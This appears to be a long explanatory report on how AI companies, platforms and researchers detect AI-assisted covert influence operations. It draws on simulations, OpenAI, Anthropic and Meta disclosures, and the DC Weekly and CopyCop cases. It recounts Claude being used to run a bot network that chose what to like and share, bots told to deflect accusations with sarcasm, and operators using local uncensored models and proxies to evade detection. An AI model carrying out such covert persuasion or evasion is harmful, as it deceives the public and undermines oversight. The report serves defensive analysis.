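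Orlando's ordinary agents also stayed fairly distinct from one another despite using one model, unlike the ordinary channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram. The two studies used different measures, but varied personalities and opposing politics may have kept Orlando's agents distinct, while the Telegram channels were all reacting to the same war news. How well widespread AI writing hides a campaign may therefore depend on what ordinary people use AI to write about.

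### A campaign with up to 110,000 agents

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger campaigns. Their main runs had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, and one test of the software had ten times as many of each. A hidden manager received progress reports and sent the operators private guidance. The campaign had ten phases, starting with studying the audience and creating ordinary-looking accounts before any campaign posts appeared.

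The researchers ran each main scenario 13 times with operators and 13 times without. Compared with the runs without operators, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

These numbers depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, their opinion moves by:

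change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

An AI judge estimates the post's persuasiveness and direction, and its confidence in that reading. If persuasiveness is 0.5, trust 0.4, the update rate 0.1 and confidence 0.8, with the other terms at 1, the reader's opinion moves by 0.016 points. If the researchers set the update rate to 0.2 instead, the same post moves the same reader's opinion by 0.032. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

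How far campaign topics spread among civilians matters more for detection. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, 43% of the civilian posts the researchers measured were about its topic, compared with 4% in the campaign on Russia and insects. The researchers didn't measure this in the runs without operators, so some of those conversations might have happened anyway. But if a campaign gets civilians talking about its topic, a search for that topic will bring up many innocent people.

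The operators scored 1.000 on a measure of coordinated posting in every run of both scenarios, but Olejnik and colleagues didn't test whether a detector could use that measure to distinguish them from other users.

### What a simulation can't establish

In a simulation, researchers have the ground truth that real platforms lack, and they can change one feature at a time to see which traces disappear. Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, since defenders can't see inside an operator's system.

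But a simulation can't show how many real operations leave the same traces, or how many ordinary people do. Those rates depend on real users, real recommendation systems and operators who react when they lose accounts. The choice of model matters too, because Olejnik and colleagues mostly used one model, and their preliminary runs with others suggested that the campaign messages could vary.

A detector trained on simulated accounts may also learn quirks of the simulation, as happened with BotSim. A detector that does well in one simulation should at least have to do well in another with different models and rules, and then on a real operation that was not used to design it.

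### Which traces might remain

An influence operation has to promote its cause eventually, so even if every agent has a different voice, its accounts should favour the same side more often than ordinary accounts do. This bias may become visible over months.

Suppose 60 agents and 10,000 ordinary accounts discuss local news in Port Ellery. Each time the harbour sale makes the news, an agent has a 40% chance of posting in favour of it and an ordinary account has a 10% chance. After five such stories, an investigator flags every account that has posted in favour at least twice. This flags about 66% of the agents but also 8% of the ordinary accounts, so about one in 20 flagged accounts is an agent. After 20 stories, the investigator flags every account that has posted in favour at least six times. This flags 87% of the agents and 1.1% of the ordinary accounts, so about a third of the flagged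 accounts are agents.

This example makes the problem look easier than it is because it assumes that all ordinary accounts are equally interested, when the town's most enthusiastic sincere supporters would comment on nearly every story. An operator could also replace accounts every few months so that none built up much of a record. Still, monitoring accounts for longer takes an investigator relatively little effort. The planted Telegram campaigns lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show how much the extra time would help.

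Timing is another possible trace. The Telegram commenters all responded to the Grinch video within minutes, but agents can easily add delays, and they can also avoid the weekday office hours that PromptPasta's accounts kept. Changes of strategy may be harder to disguise. If a manager sends new guidance to hundreds of agents, their subjects or tactics may shift at about the same time, without any news to explain it. Neither simulation tested this as a detection method, and a sincere campaign group would also shift after a meeting.

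Getting working accounts is still an obstacle. If Sellek's figures are right, nine out of ten accounts that IntelEye bought were useless, so each working account cost ten times the purchase price. The figures don't show whether the sellers supplied dead accounts or the platforms blocked them. AI makes writing much cheaper, but operators still need platforms to accept their new accounts. They may also need servers, phone numbers and network connections, and reusing any of these can link accounts that have no public connection.

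Links to known operations can also expose new accounts. In late 2025 Meta disrupted an Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages that built relationships with people before introducing political messages. The Record reports that Meta found it through coordinated behaviour and links to Iranian operations it already knew about. Friendly, varied conversation wouldn't have hidden those links. New operators would have fewer of them, so this method may not find them.

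### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues expect detection and evasion to remain an arms race, so they aim to make operations more expensive and more likely to fail. They suggest that platforms continuously scan live activity for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of the results. Platforms may have little reason to do this well voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. If the law required it, a government could enforce the requirement selectively against platforms it dislikes. Operators could also train agents to imitate a real grassroots campaign.

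Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. But a swarm could file false reports against its opponents. Because operation accounts are rare, wrong labels would also be common, and each wrong label would give people an easy excuse to dismiss a real critic as a bot.

Governments or civic groups might also use their own AI agents to answer a campaign, with clear labels showing who runs them. Schroeder and colleagues consider this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent. They would allow it only under independent oversight and public rules about what counts as manipulation.

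The proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies that share evidence in a standard form. It would combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblower reports, which could help when each platform has data on only part of a campaign. It would still depend on companies agreeing to share data, or on laws that require them to.

Another option is to shut down the sellers of fake accounts. IntelEye says it bought 10,000 of them. Shutting down sellers would raise costs for many operators at once, and their payment records might help investigators identify past customers.

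### Proving that an account holder is human

Platforms could also require proof that each account belongs to a real person. In a typical design, an organisation checks a person once, perhaps using an identity document or an eye scan, and issues them a digital credential. The platform can confirm that the credential is valid without learning the person's name. If the system also limits each person to one account, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 people or their stolen credentials.

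The privacy risks could be serious. A leaked eye scan can't be changed as easily as a leaked password. A system that requires official identification would shut out the millions of people online who have none. Activists and whistleblowers may need to post without being traceable, so a record linking credentials to names would be dangerous if their government obtained it.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic checks in case someone has hijacked an account. They also mention a small subscription fee. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which might deter a spammer but would be unlikely to deter a government. The payments could still leave useful records, though a fee would exclude people who can't pay online.

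Even a perfect check would establish only that a person holds the account, and that person might let an AI agent write everything. Olejnik and colleagues point to "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post centrally planned AI content from their own accounts, all of which would pass the check. A small network could also pass if enough people were willing to lend out their credentials. A network of 35 accounts, the number Meta removed in August, would need only 35 such people.

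## What can AI companies find in their own records?

An AI company can see parts of an influence operation that nobody else can, including the operators' instructions, drafts they never posted and requests its model refused. Some operators also use chatbots to write progress reports for their bosses, and these can describe the whole operation. Company records are the best available evidence of what AI did for an operation, but they have large gaps. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and if operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, its maker has no record of it. Outsiders also depend on what the company decides to publish.

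### From a lead to a matching post

Some investigations start with an alert from software. Anthropic uses classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's replies for signs of harm, and tools that look for patterns of misuse across many conversations. Others start with a tip, such as the case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which began with a lead from WhatsApp.

A tip can expose accounts that software would probably miss. All Eyes on Wagner (2026), an investigative group that follows Russian influence networks, obtained invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions costing a little over €20 a month. The email addresses on them led to a coordinator in the Central African Republic for one such network, Politology. OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a set of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. The users had mostly asked for translations and summaries of press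 coverage, and All Eyes on Wagner points out that such requests wouldn't immediately trigger any safeguards. Anthropic was still investigating the Claude account when the group published its findings in July.

After the first lead, most of the published cases follow roughly the same steps:

1. Find other accounts that seem to belong to the same operators.
2. Read what they asked for and what the model produced.
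3. Search the internet for the same text, image or hashtag.
4. Examine the accounts and websites that published it, which may lead to others that never used the model.

The companies publish little about how they do the first step, presumably because operators would use the details to avoid it.

The third step can settle whether a model wrote a particular comment, which AI-text detectors usually can't. Suppose a customer's log contains a 30-word comment that the model generated at 9:02, praising the sale of Port Ellery's harbour, and the same words appear on Facebook at 9:40. Two people would almost never write the same 30 words by chance, so the Facebook comment very probably came from that conversation, however human it sounds. But if the Facebook comment had appeared at 8:40, before the model generated the text, the customer might have pasted in a stranger's comment and asked the model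 to check the spelling.

Even an exact match between a chatbot's output and a post doesn't show how the account got the text. OpenAI found X and Telegram accounts that had posted exact copies of comments a Rybar-linked user generated with its models, but it couldn't confirm how the accounts got them. Those accounts also seem to have posted material that didn't come from OpenAI's models.

Operators can weaken the match between generated and published text by rewriting it. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes a user who generated articles and apparently rephrased them before publication. OpenAI used a model to compare the meaning of a generated text with that of a published one, and concluded that the second was very likely a rewrite of the first. This is weaker evidence than an exact match, because two articles about the same news can resemble each other. The websites that published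 the articles had already been publicly linked to Iranian operations, which makes a coincidence less likely.

One ChatGPT user had written for websites belonging to two Iranian operations that analysts had treated as separate. The shared account suggests a connection, at least among the people doing the work, but doesn't prove that the operations had the same management. An outsider comparing the websites could not have seen the shared account.

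### A plan that ChatGPT refused to write

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user wanted to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, and stir up anger about living costs and US tariffs. The user also planned to pose as foreign residents, using fake email accounts, and complain to politicians about her views on immigration.

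ChatGPT refused to help a user with an influence campaign. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The status report mentioned a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. The posts contained memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about US tariffs, and many of the accounts were created in late October. In November a similar hashtag appeared in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel had posted the same video under both hashtags, which suggests that the operators had corrected the wording.

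This evidence is strong because the user described the campaign's themes about two weeks before the posts appeared. If the posts had already been online, the user could have invented a status report to take credit for them.

Public evidence supports some of the user's other claims less strongly. The user described a plan to fill Bluesky with fake accounts in dissidents' names before the real people could join. OpenAI found five accounts there imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. The user also claimed that operators had got Hui's X account restricted by provoking him into arguments and then filing thousands of false reports about his replies. The account was restricted in November 2025, but only X would know why.

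Another prompt described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That name matches the logo of revealscum.com, a site OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. By itself, this match is weaker evidence than the hashtag, because anyone could have read about the site by then. The false reports of Jie Lijian's death are also weaker evidence, because Voice of America's Chinese service had covered them in 2023.

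No outsider can check the claims about the operation's size. The user wrote of 300 operators in one province, similar teams in other provinces, and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. The reports were less flattering about results. One recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. That is a success rate below 0.3% by the unit's own count. The YouTube videos about Takaichi had at most four views each. (The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only the remains.)

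None of the posts OpenAI found appears to have come from its own models. The user said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If operators did write the posts with these models, no AI company had a log of them. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because a user asked for help with its paperwork.

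### Data centres, tariffs and a strategy for Facebook

In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned, both probably from China. Users in the first group posed as Americans and generated comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. These appeared on X alongside links to real news stories about power prices. An outsider could not tell from the posts that the users had written their prompts in Chinese, or that they probably worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments.

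The operators also uploaded work reports, one of which set out a strategy for Facebook. It recommended building believable personas with everyday content, testing different topics and formats, and buying ads to extend unpaid reach. It also advised keeping backup accounts and separating accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't detect coordination. The report is direct evidence that some operators design their networks to defeat the similarity searches researchers use.

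However, a strategy document doesn't show that anybody followed it. OpenAI describes the posts as appearing on several platforms, but in its overall rating it places the activity on only one. The examples it published are all from X.

The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other prompts used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users worked for.

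OpenAI then used public behaviour on X to link the case to accounts that had posted false stories about stolen ChatGPT data but had no match in its logs. Accounts from both sets once quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post looked inauthentic, were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently of OpenAI's assessment. The suspensions support the finding that the accounts were inauthentic, but they don't show that the same people ran both sets. To link the two sets, OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence an outside researcher would have.

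### A think tank exposed by its own advertising

The August case began with AI-generated social media posts that promoted articles by the International Burke Institute. OpenAI followed the links to the institute's website, which was the core of the operation, although its text had not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied. One copied article, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

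The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and replies to Substack users, often asking them to follow the institute. An investigator who looked only for AI-generated text would have found a minor advertising campaign and missed the institute's copied research.

The records also connected the institute to other outlets. One operator generated German-language posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. The logos suggest a connection more strongly than the summaries do, because an outsider might want a summary of a channel but is less likely to design its logo.

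Outsiders could confirm a lot in this case because anyone can compare a copied article with the original. Fortune contacted one listed author, who hadn't known the site was using her name, and noticed that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, recognised at least three of its current and former experts on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute.

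These checks show that the institute misrepresented its experts and its research. The finding that Russians were promoting it depends much more on OpenAI's account data, which nobody else can examine.

### Reports to the boss

In October OpenAI described an operation it named "Dark Clark", run from Russia and aimed at Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them using its models to create the campaign material itself, but the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

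The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. The operators hired researchers under the false name Mia Clark, paid their salaries and directed their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. OpenAI believes the staff worked in good faith and "had no idea" who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

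This part of the operation would have been very hard to find from public material. Real people wrote the articles, so a test for AI text would correctly classify most of them as human-written. This part also did not need a network of fake accounts posting in unison.

In another scheme, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. They reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

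The news stories show that the hoax reached the media, but they don't confirm everything the operators wrote about it. OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". People writing to a boss have a reason to exaggerate, so the operators' reports are better evidence of what they were trying to do than of how well it went. The most useful parts are details that an investigator can check elsewhere, such as a date, a hashtag or the name of a school.

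Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that the records still revealed new information about known campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

Outsiders usually need a leak to see documents like these. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, worked with 76 internal documents (1,431 pages) from a Russian influence network. An anonymous source had sent them to the editor of the African newspaper The Continent. An AI company can receive similar material because operators want help with their writing. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to help write their performance reviews.

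### The journalists who didn't exist

OpenAI's other October case, "Bogus Bylines", was the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists. Its operators wrote prompts mostly in Persian and used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write internal reports and pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that the articles ran in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The total of almost 100 articles includes republished ones.

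OpenAI didn't name the outlets, but NPR identified two, according to Bot Mutiny. One was the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where users publish without staff review. The other was Middle East Monitor, a British publication, which didn't respond to NPR's questions.

An outsider can therefore read some of the articles and look for evidence that their authors exist. An editor could have done the same before publication, perhaps by asking for a video call. Only OpenAI could see the drafts and Persian instructions. Even with them, it couldn't identify the people responsible, although it thought the work looked like a commercial firm's campaign for a client.

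### What Claude decided

In 2025 Anthropic banned a customer who was selling "influence as a service". The customer used Claude to direct more than a hundred social media bot accounts, which pushed the political narratives of several clients.

Claude also decided when the accounts should comment on, like or share posts by real users, according to Candid.Technology, a technology news site. The accounts had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm if somebody accused them of being bots. The network served at least four campaigns, which resembled state-sponsored work, but Anthropic found no link to a state.

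The company's records can show what the model decided, including which posts to like, and why it was told a particular post mattered. A like contains no text, so examining the account's writing couldn't show that an AI had chosen to give it. With only public data, a researcher could at best notice that the accounts tended to like the same things.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider set of cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Influence operations were one of seven kinds of misuse in the report. Outsiders could have found more evidence of some operations than of others. A researcher could have spotted the French advertising agency's network from its matching articles, but would have needed a leak to see the staff contracts from the Central African Republic.

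The operators in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no influence operations that used its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos, during that period.

### Operators who use several models

How much an AI company can find depends on which tasks the operator gives to its models:

| How the operator works | What AI companies' records may contain |
|---|---|
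| Uses one company's chatbot for everything | The prompts, drafts and any reports, all in one place |
| Writes scripts with one company's model and makes videos with another's | The scripts at one company and the videos at the other |
| Writes posts with a local open-weight model and reports with a chatbot | Descriptions of the operation, but none of its posts |
| Uses only local open-weight models | Nothing |

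Stop News, the operation with the AI newsreader, belongs in the second row. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) also describes it as a repeat offender, since the company had exposed it a year earlier. A banned operator can open new accounts or go elsewhere.

The customer in Anthropic's influence-as-a-service case may also have used more than one AI company's models. OpenAI (2025) linked that operation to one it had exposed in 2024 under the name A2Z. This link gives some outside support for Anthropic's finding and also shows why a single company's records can make an operation look smaller or newer than it was.

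Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an Iranian operation that posted comments from more than a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network. OpenAI could see who had generated the comments, and Meta had its own data on the Instagram account.

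Sharing can't help with the last row of the table, because no AI company receives the prompts. If someone rents a computer to run the model, the hosting company may have billing or network records, but those wouldn't normally show what the model wrote. The agent-run campaigns that the New York Times described used open-weight models, so this gap already affects investigations.

For the same reason, a company that finds no match can't conclude that people wrote a text unaided. OpenAI's evidence suggested that some of the Burke Institute's text had been machine-translated.

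It isn't clear why operators with access to local models keep using American chatbots, since the companies that run them ban operators they catch. OpenAI said it couldn't determine why the two Chinese groups in its June report had done so. Convenience and better English are both plausible reasons. If the reason is mostly convenience, a few more exposures might persuade careful operators to write their reports on their own machines too. The sort of evidence that revealed "cyber special operations" and "Dark Clark" would then become much rarer, even if the number of operations stayed the same.

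### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years or so to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI noticed that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. That may well be true in general, but the pattern comes only from operations that OpenAI detected, investigated and decided to publish, which could easily differ from the ones it missed or left out.

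Anthropic describes its September cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found and says they aren't typical misuse. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how often people use Claude for influence operations, or what most of those people do with it. An operation with unusual staff contracts is more likely to be reported than another batch of routine political comments.

The reports also leave out most of the evidence. A company may publish a few prompts, screenshots and website names, but outsiders don't get the complete conversations or the data that tied the accounts together. They also can't see how many suspicious accounts turned out to be innocent, so they can't calculate the company's false positive rate. A customer whose account the company closed by mistake wouldn't appear in the published cases.

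Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Full logs could expose private information about the operators' targets, and details of the detection methods would help future operators avoid detection. But companies also have interests of their own. In June, OpenAI exposed a campaign against data centres, which it needs for its business, and another that spread false claims about ChatGPT. In its report, OpenAI presented American AI infrastructure as worth defending from foreign interference. This doesn't mean the findings were wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that the posts drew on real public concerns and attracted little or no engagement. Still, readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have given the same attention to a similar campaign in favour of data centres.

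Independent researchers could check a random sample of a company's investigations under a confidentiality agreement, including the ones that ended without a ban. Without publishing any prompts, they could report how often they agreed with the company's conclusions and whether the published cases resembled the rest.

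## What can social media platforms and outside investigators find?

Social media platforms can find networks that outsiders would miss, because they can see how accounts log in, which devices they use and who pays for their ads. Rewording the posts with AI doesn't change any of these signals. Outside investigators do best when an operation runs websites, since registering and hosting a website leaves public traces. But they have lost much of their access to social media data, and before the November 2026 midterms they also had less help from the US government.

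### What a platform can see

Each time someone uses an account, the platform can record the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection), the time, and details of the phone or browser. It also has the email address or phone number from sign-up, any backup contact for password recovery, and payment details if the account buys ads. Two accounts with different names and writing styles may still share a phone or a backup contact.

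Some of these links are much stronger than others. Thousands of strangers can share an IP address on a university or mobile network, and a family may share a tablet. If sixty supposedly unrelated residents of Port Ellery shared one recovery phone number, that would be much harder to explain innocently.

Operators know about these signals and try to hide them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes three networks that did this. An Iranian network aimed at several African countries used clean devices and proxies, which are servers that hide where a connection comes from. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its invented people supposedly lived. Another Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, kept separate staff and devices for each of its fake news brands. Meta caught all three but didn't explain which signals exposed them.

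Hiding these signals is hard because the operator has to get it right every time. Suppose an operator logs in to each of 60 accounts once a day for 30 days, for a total of 1,800 logins. If they forget to use the proxy once in every 1,000 logins on average, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999^1,800, or about 83%. An AI agent may forget less often than a person, but one wrong setting could expose all 60 accounts at once.

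The way accounts are created can also reveal that they are fake before they post anything. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they looked old enough to seem trustworthy. They offered almost no text for a detector to analyze. Meta reported them as a fraud problem, but influence operators get accounts from the same market. A network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, appears to have got some of its fake profiles from account farms.

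Payments can also provide evidence. The operators behind the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank, spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads and paid in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, an odd mix for an Israeli organization. Outside investigators might see the ads, but not whose card paid for them.

### When every network uses AI

Meta identified generative AI in every influence network it described in August 2026. The uses ranged from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. Meta says that it found the networks through behaviour, technical indicators and connections between accounts, and that these methods still work against operations that use AI.

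The cases give limited support to that claim because they include only networks that Meta caught. OpenAI also helped Meta find the Burke Institute by sharing information from its own investigation.

Several of the networks used AI for one task but revealed themselves through another. A pro-Ukrainian network, which Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, used AI to write unique articles for its websites, but one group of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession. A commercial operation in Israel had more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts, some of which used AI to write comments that suited each post. The comments promoted a small set of main accounts. Better writing wouldn't hide this arrangement, which the operators called "Mother-Child".

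Influence operations sometimes use entirely genuine text. One Russian campaign promoted real Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, and ran surveys to measure whether Americans liked him. Testing those articles for AI or falsehoods would have found nothing wrong, because the deception was about who was promoting them.

### What the platforms publish

For each network, Meta usually publishes the number of accounts removed, their followers, any ad spending, the suspected country of origin and a few sample posts. It also shares technical indicators, such as website names, with other researchers. It doesn't publish the login records behind claims such as "links to individuals in Russia", so readers have to trust its judgement on those claims.

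Meta's reports now come out less often, but each one covers at least as much as before. A list kept by Meta (2026) shows that it published quarterly until May 2025, then in December and March 2026. The next report came out in August. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covered three new networks and an update on Doppelgänger. The August 2026 report has nine case studies and a longer section on Doppelgänger and its offshoots.

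Meta's August report has "second half" on its cover but mostly describes work from the first half of 2026. On this schedule, readers may not learn until 2027 what the company removed in the last weeks before the midterms. Meta can announce urgent cases separately, though, as it did for Moldova in October 2024.

Other companies have published different kinds of evidence. In 2024 and 2025, Google's quarterly bulletins typically described each operation in a sentence or two, giving the number of YouTube channels closed and the country behind them. TikTok published a short description of each network with its account and follower counts. Microsoft wrote longer analyses of Russian, Iranian and Chinese activity around the 2024 US election, but these contained few lists of accounts.

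Twitter's archive of removed accounts provided much more evidence than reports that contain only a company's conclusions, because it included the accounts' posts and outsiders could run their own tests on them. The releases ended in 2022, and such reports can't replace them, even if they are published often.

### Following a website

An operation that runs its own websites leaves traces that anybody can look up. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation:

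| Trace | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Registration date or email | One person registered many sites together | A dealer bought the names in bulk |
| Server address | Several sites sit on one server | Unrelated customers use the same cheap hosting |
| Visitor-tracking code | One person collects traffic data from several sites | A web designer has many clients, or reused a template |
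| Archived page | The site once had another name or owner | Somebody sold it |
| Reused image | A "journalist" has a stranger's face | Both sites bought the same stock photo |

Evidence is stronger when several traces support the same conclusion. *Unmasking the operators*, a European Broadcasting Union tutorial for journalists, recommends confirming a technical pattern by at least two independent methods. It also recommends saving every important page and immediately calculating a hash, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone edits the saved file.

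A matching hash shows that the investigator's saved file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but somebody could have edited the file before then. A copy in an independent web archive is better evidence of how the website looked, especially if the operator later deletes the original.

### DC Weekly, before and after AI

In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, as part of a Russian influence operation. The site had a professional design and a steady flow of articles, but its journalists were invented. It helped to spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, including members of the US Congress.

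In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site to study what happened when a real operation adopted AI. They downloaded its posts after researchers had identified the operation but before it was publicly exposed, so the operators had little reason to delete evidence. The site ran on WordPress, publishing software that numbers posts automatically, and gaps in the numbers suggested that only a handful of posts were missing. The analysis covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

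The first step was to find out where the articles came from. Until 20 September, each matched an article on one of a few other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. The operators had copied the text word for word and sometimes replaced the original site's name with their own.

From that day on, searches for phrases from the articles found nothing because the text had been reworded. But many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere on the same day, and the pictures still led back to the source.

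The change in wording didn't prove that AI was responsible, because the operators could have hired people to rewrite the articles. The proof came from a slip. One article from the first day of the change ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views might not be those of Fox News. (One passage of the study puts the change at around 23 September, but the analysis uses the 20th.)

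Other leaked notes described the slant the operators wanted, such as favouring Republicans and Trump over Democrats and Biden. Some contained scores for how important a story was, such as 75 for a Fox News article about the US tax authority, so the operators were probably using AI to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

Once they had a date for the switch, Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

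They also concluded that the site covered a broader range of topics, but one of their measures is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They measured how evenly each article's content was spread across topics, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, not that the site published articles on more topics. The change in sources is better evidence. After the switch, the operators took articles from Fox News and several Russian state outlets, and AI translated the Russian ones and added the slant.

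The articles were about as persuasive as before. In a survey of 880 Americans, reading articles about Ukraine from either period increased agreement with their main claims, with no significant difference between the two. Readers also found the site equally credible in both periods. Because participants were asked to read the articles, the survey can't show how many people the site persuaded in practice.

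### CopyCop and its own AI models

The operation continued after it was exposed. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, described how Clemson researchers connected DC Weekly to newly registered sites that imitated defunct American newspapers. The company calls the wider network CopyCop.

CopyCop added at least 200 websites in 2025 by September, on top of 94 aimed at Germany's election, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The operators registered 35 fake American news sites on 29 January. Most of these used Cloudflare, a service that can hide which server a website runs on, but Recorded Future concluded that all 35 almost certainly ran on the same server.

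Only six of the 35 sites had carried the network's own false stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news, apparently to build credibility until the operators needed them. An investigator who searched only for false stories would have missed those 29, but the registration date and the server connected them to the rest.

Investigators can also use new sites to find older ones. The French part of the network shared infrastructure with the website of a supposed royalist party, which was registered in August 2024. Nobody seemed to have mentioned that site online. Recorded Future called it "likely linked" to CopyCop, a level of confidence that seems about right for a site with no known false stories.

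The operators also created backup copies of French sites at web addresses that combined the names of two sites, probably to keep the content online if a site went down. But public logs of security certificates list such addresses, so each backup left a public record that the two sites were connected.

Recorded Future found good evidence that CopyCop was running AI models on its own servers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates CopyCop's sites, had talked publicly about adapting an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. A television interview with him showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Investigators also found that a site tied to him had a login page for a chat interface of the kind people use with such models.

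The evidence for which exact model was used is weaker. A leaked passage on one site gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future suggested two uncensored versions of Llama 3, partly because they were popular and had a cutoff around that time. Models often get their own cutoff wrong, so the identification is little more than an educated guess.

CopyCop stayed out of AI companies' records by running its own models, but this may also have led to more errors in its articles. Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and several articles contained confused replies about formatting. One reply described the text provided as "not entirely clear". Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so future operators may be able to run their own models without as many of these errors.

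### Who can get the data

Websites are public, but studying social media at scale usually requires the platform's cooperation. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers. Its large data packages reportedly started at $42,000 a month, which few universities could pay. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

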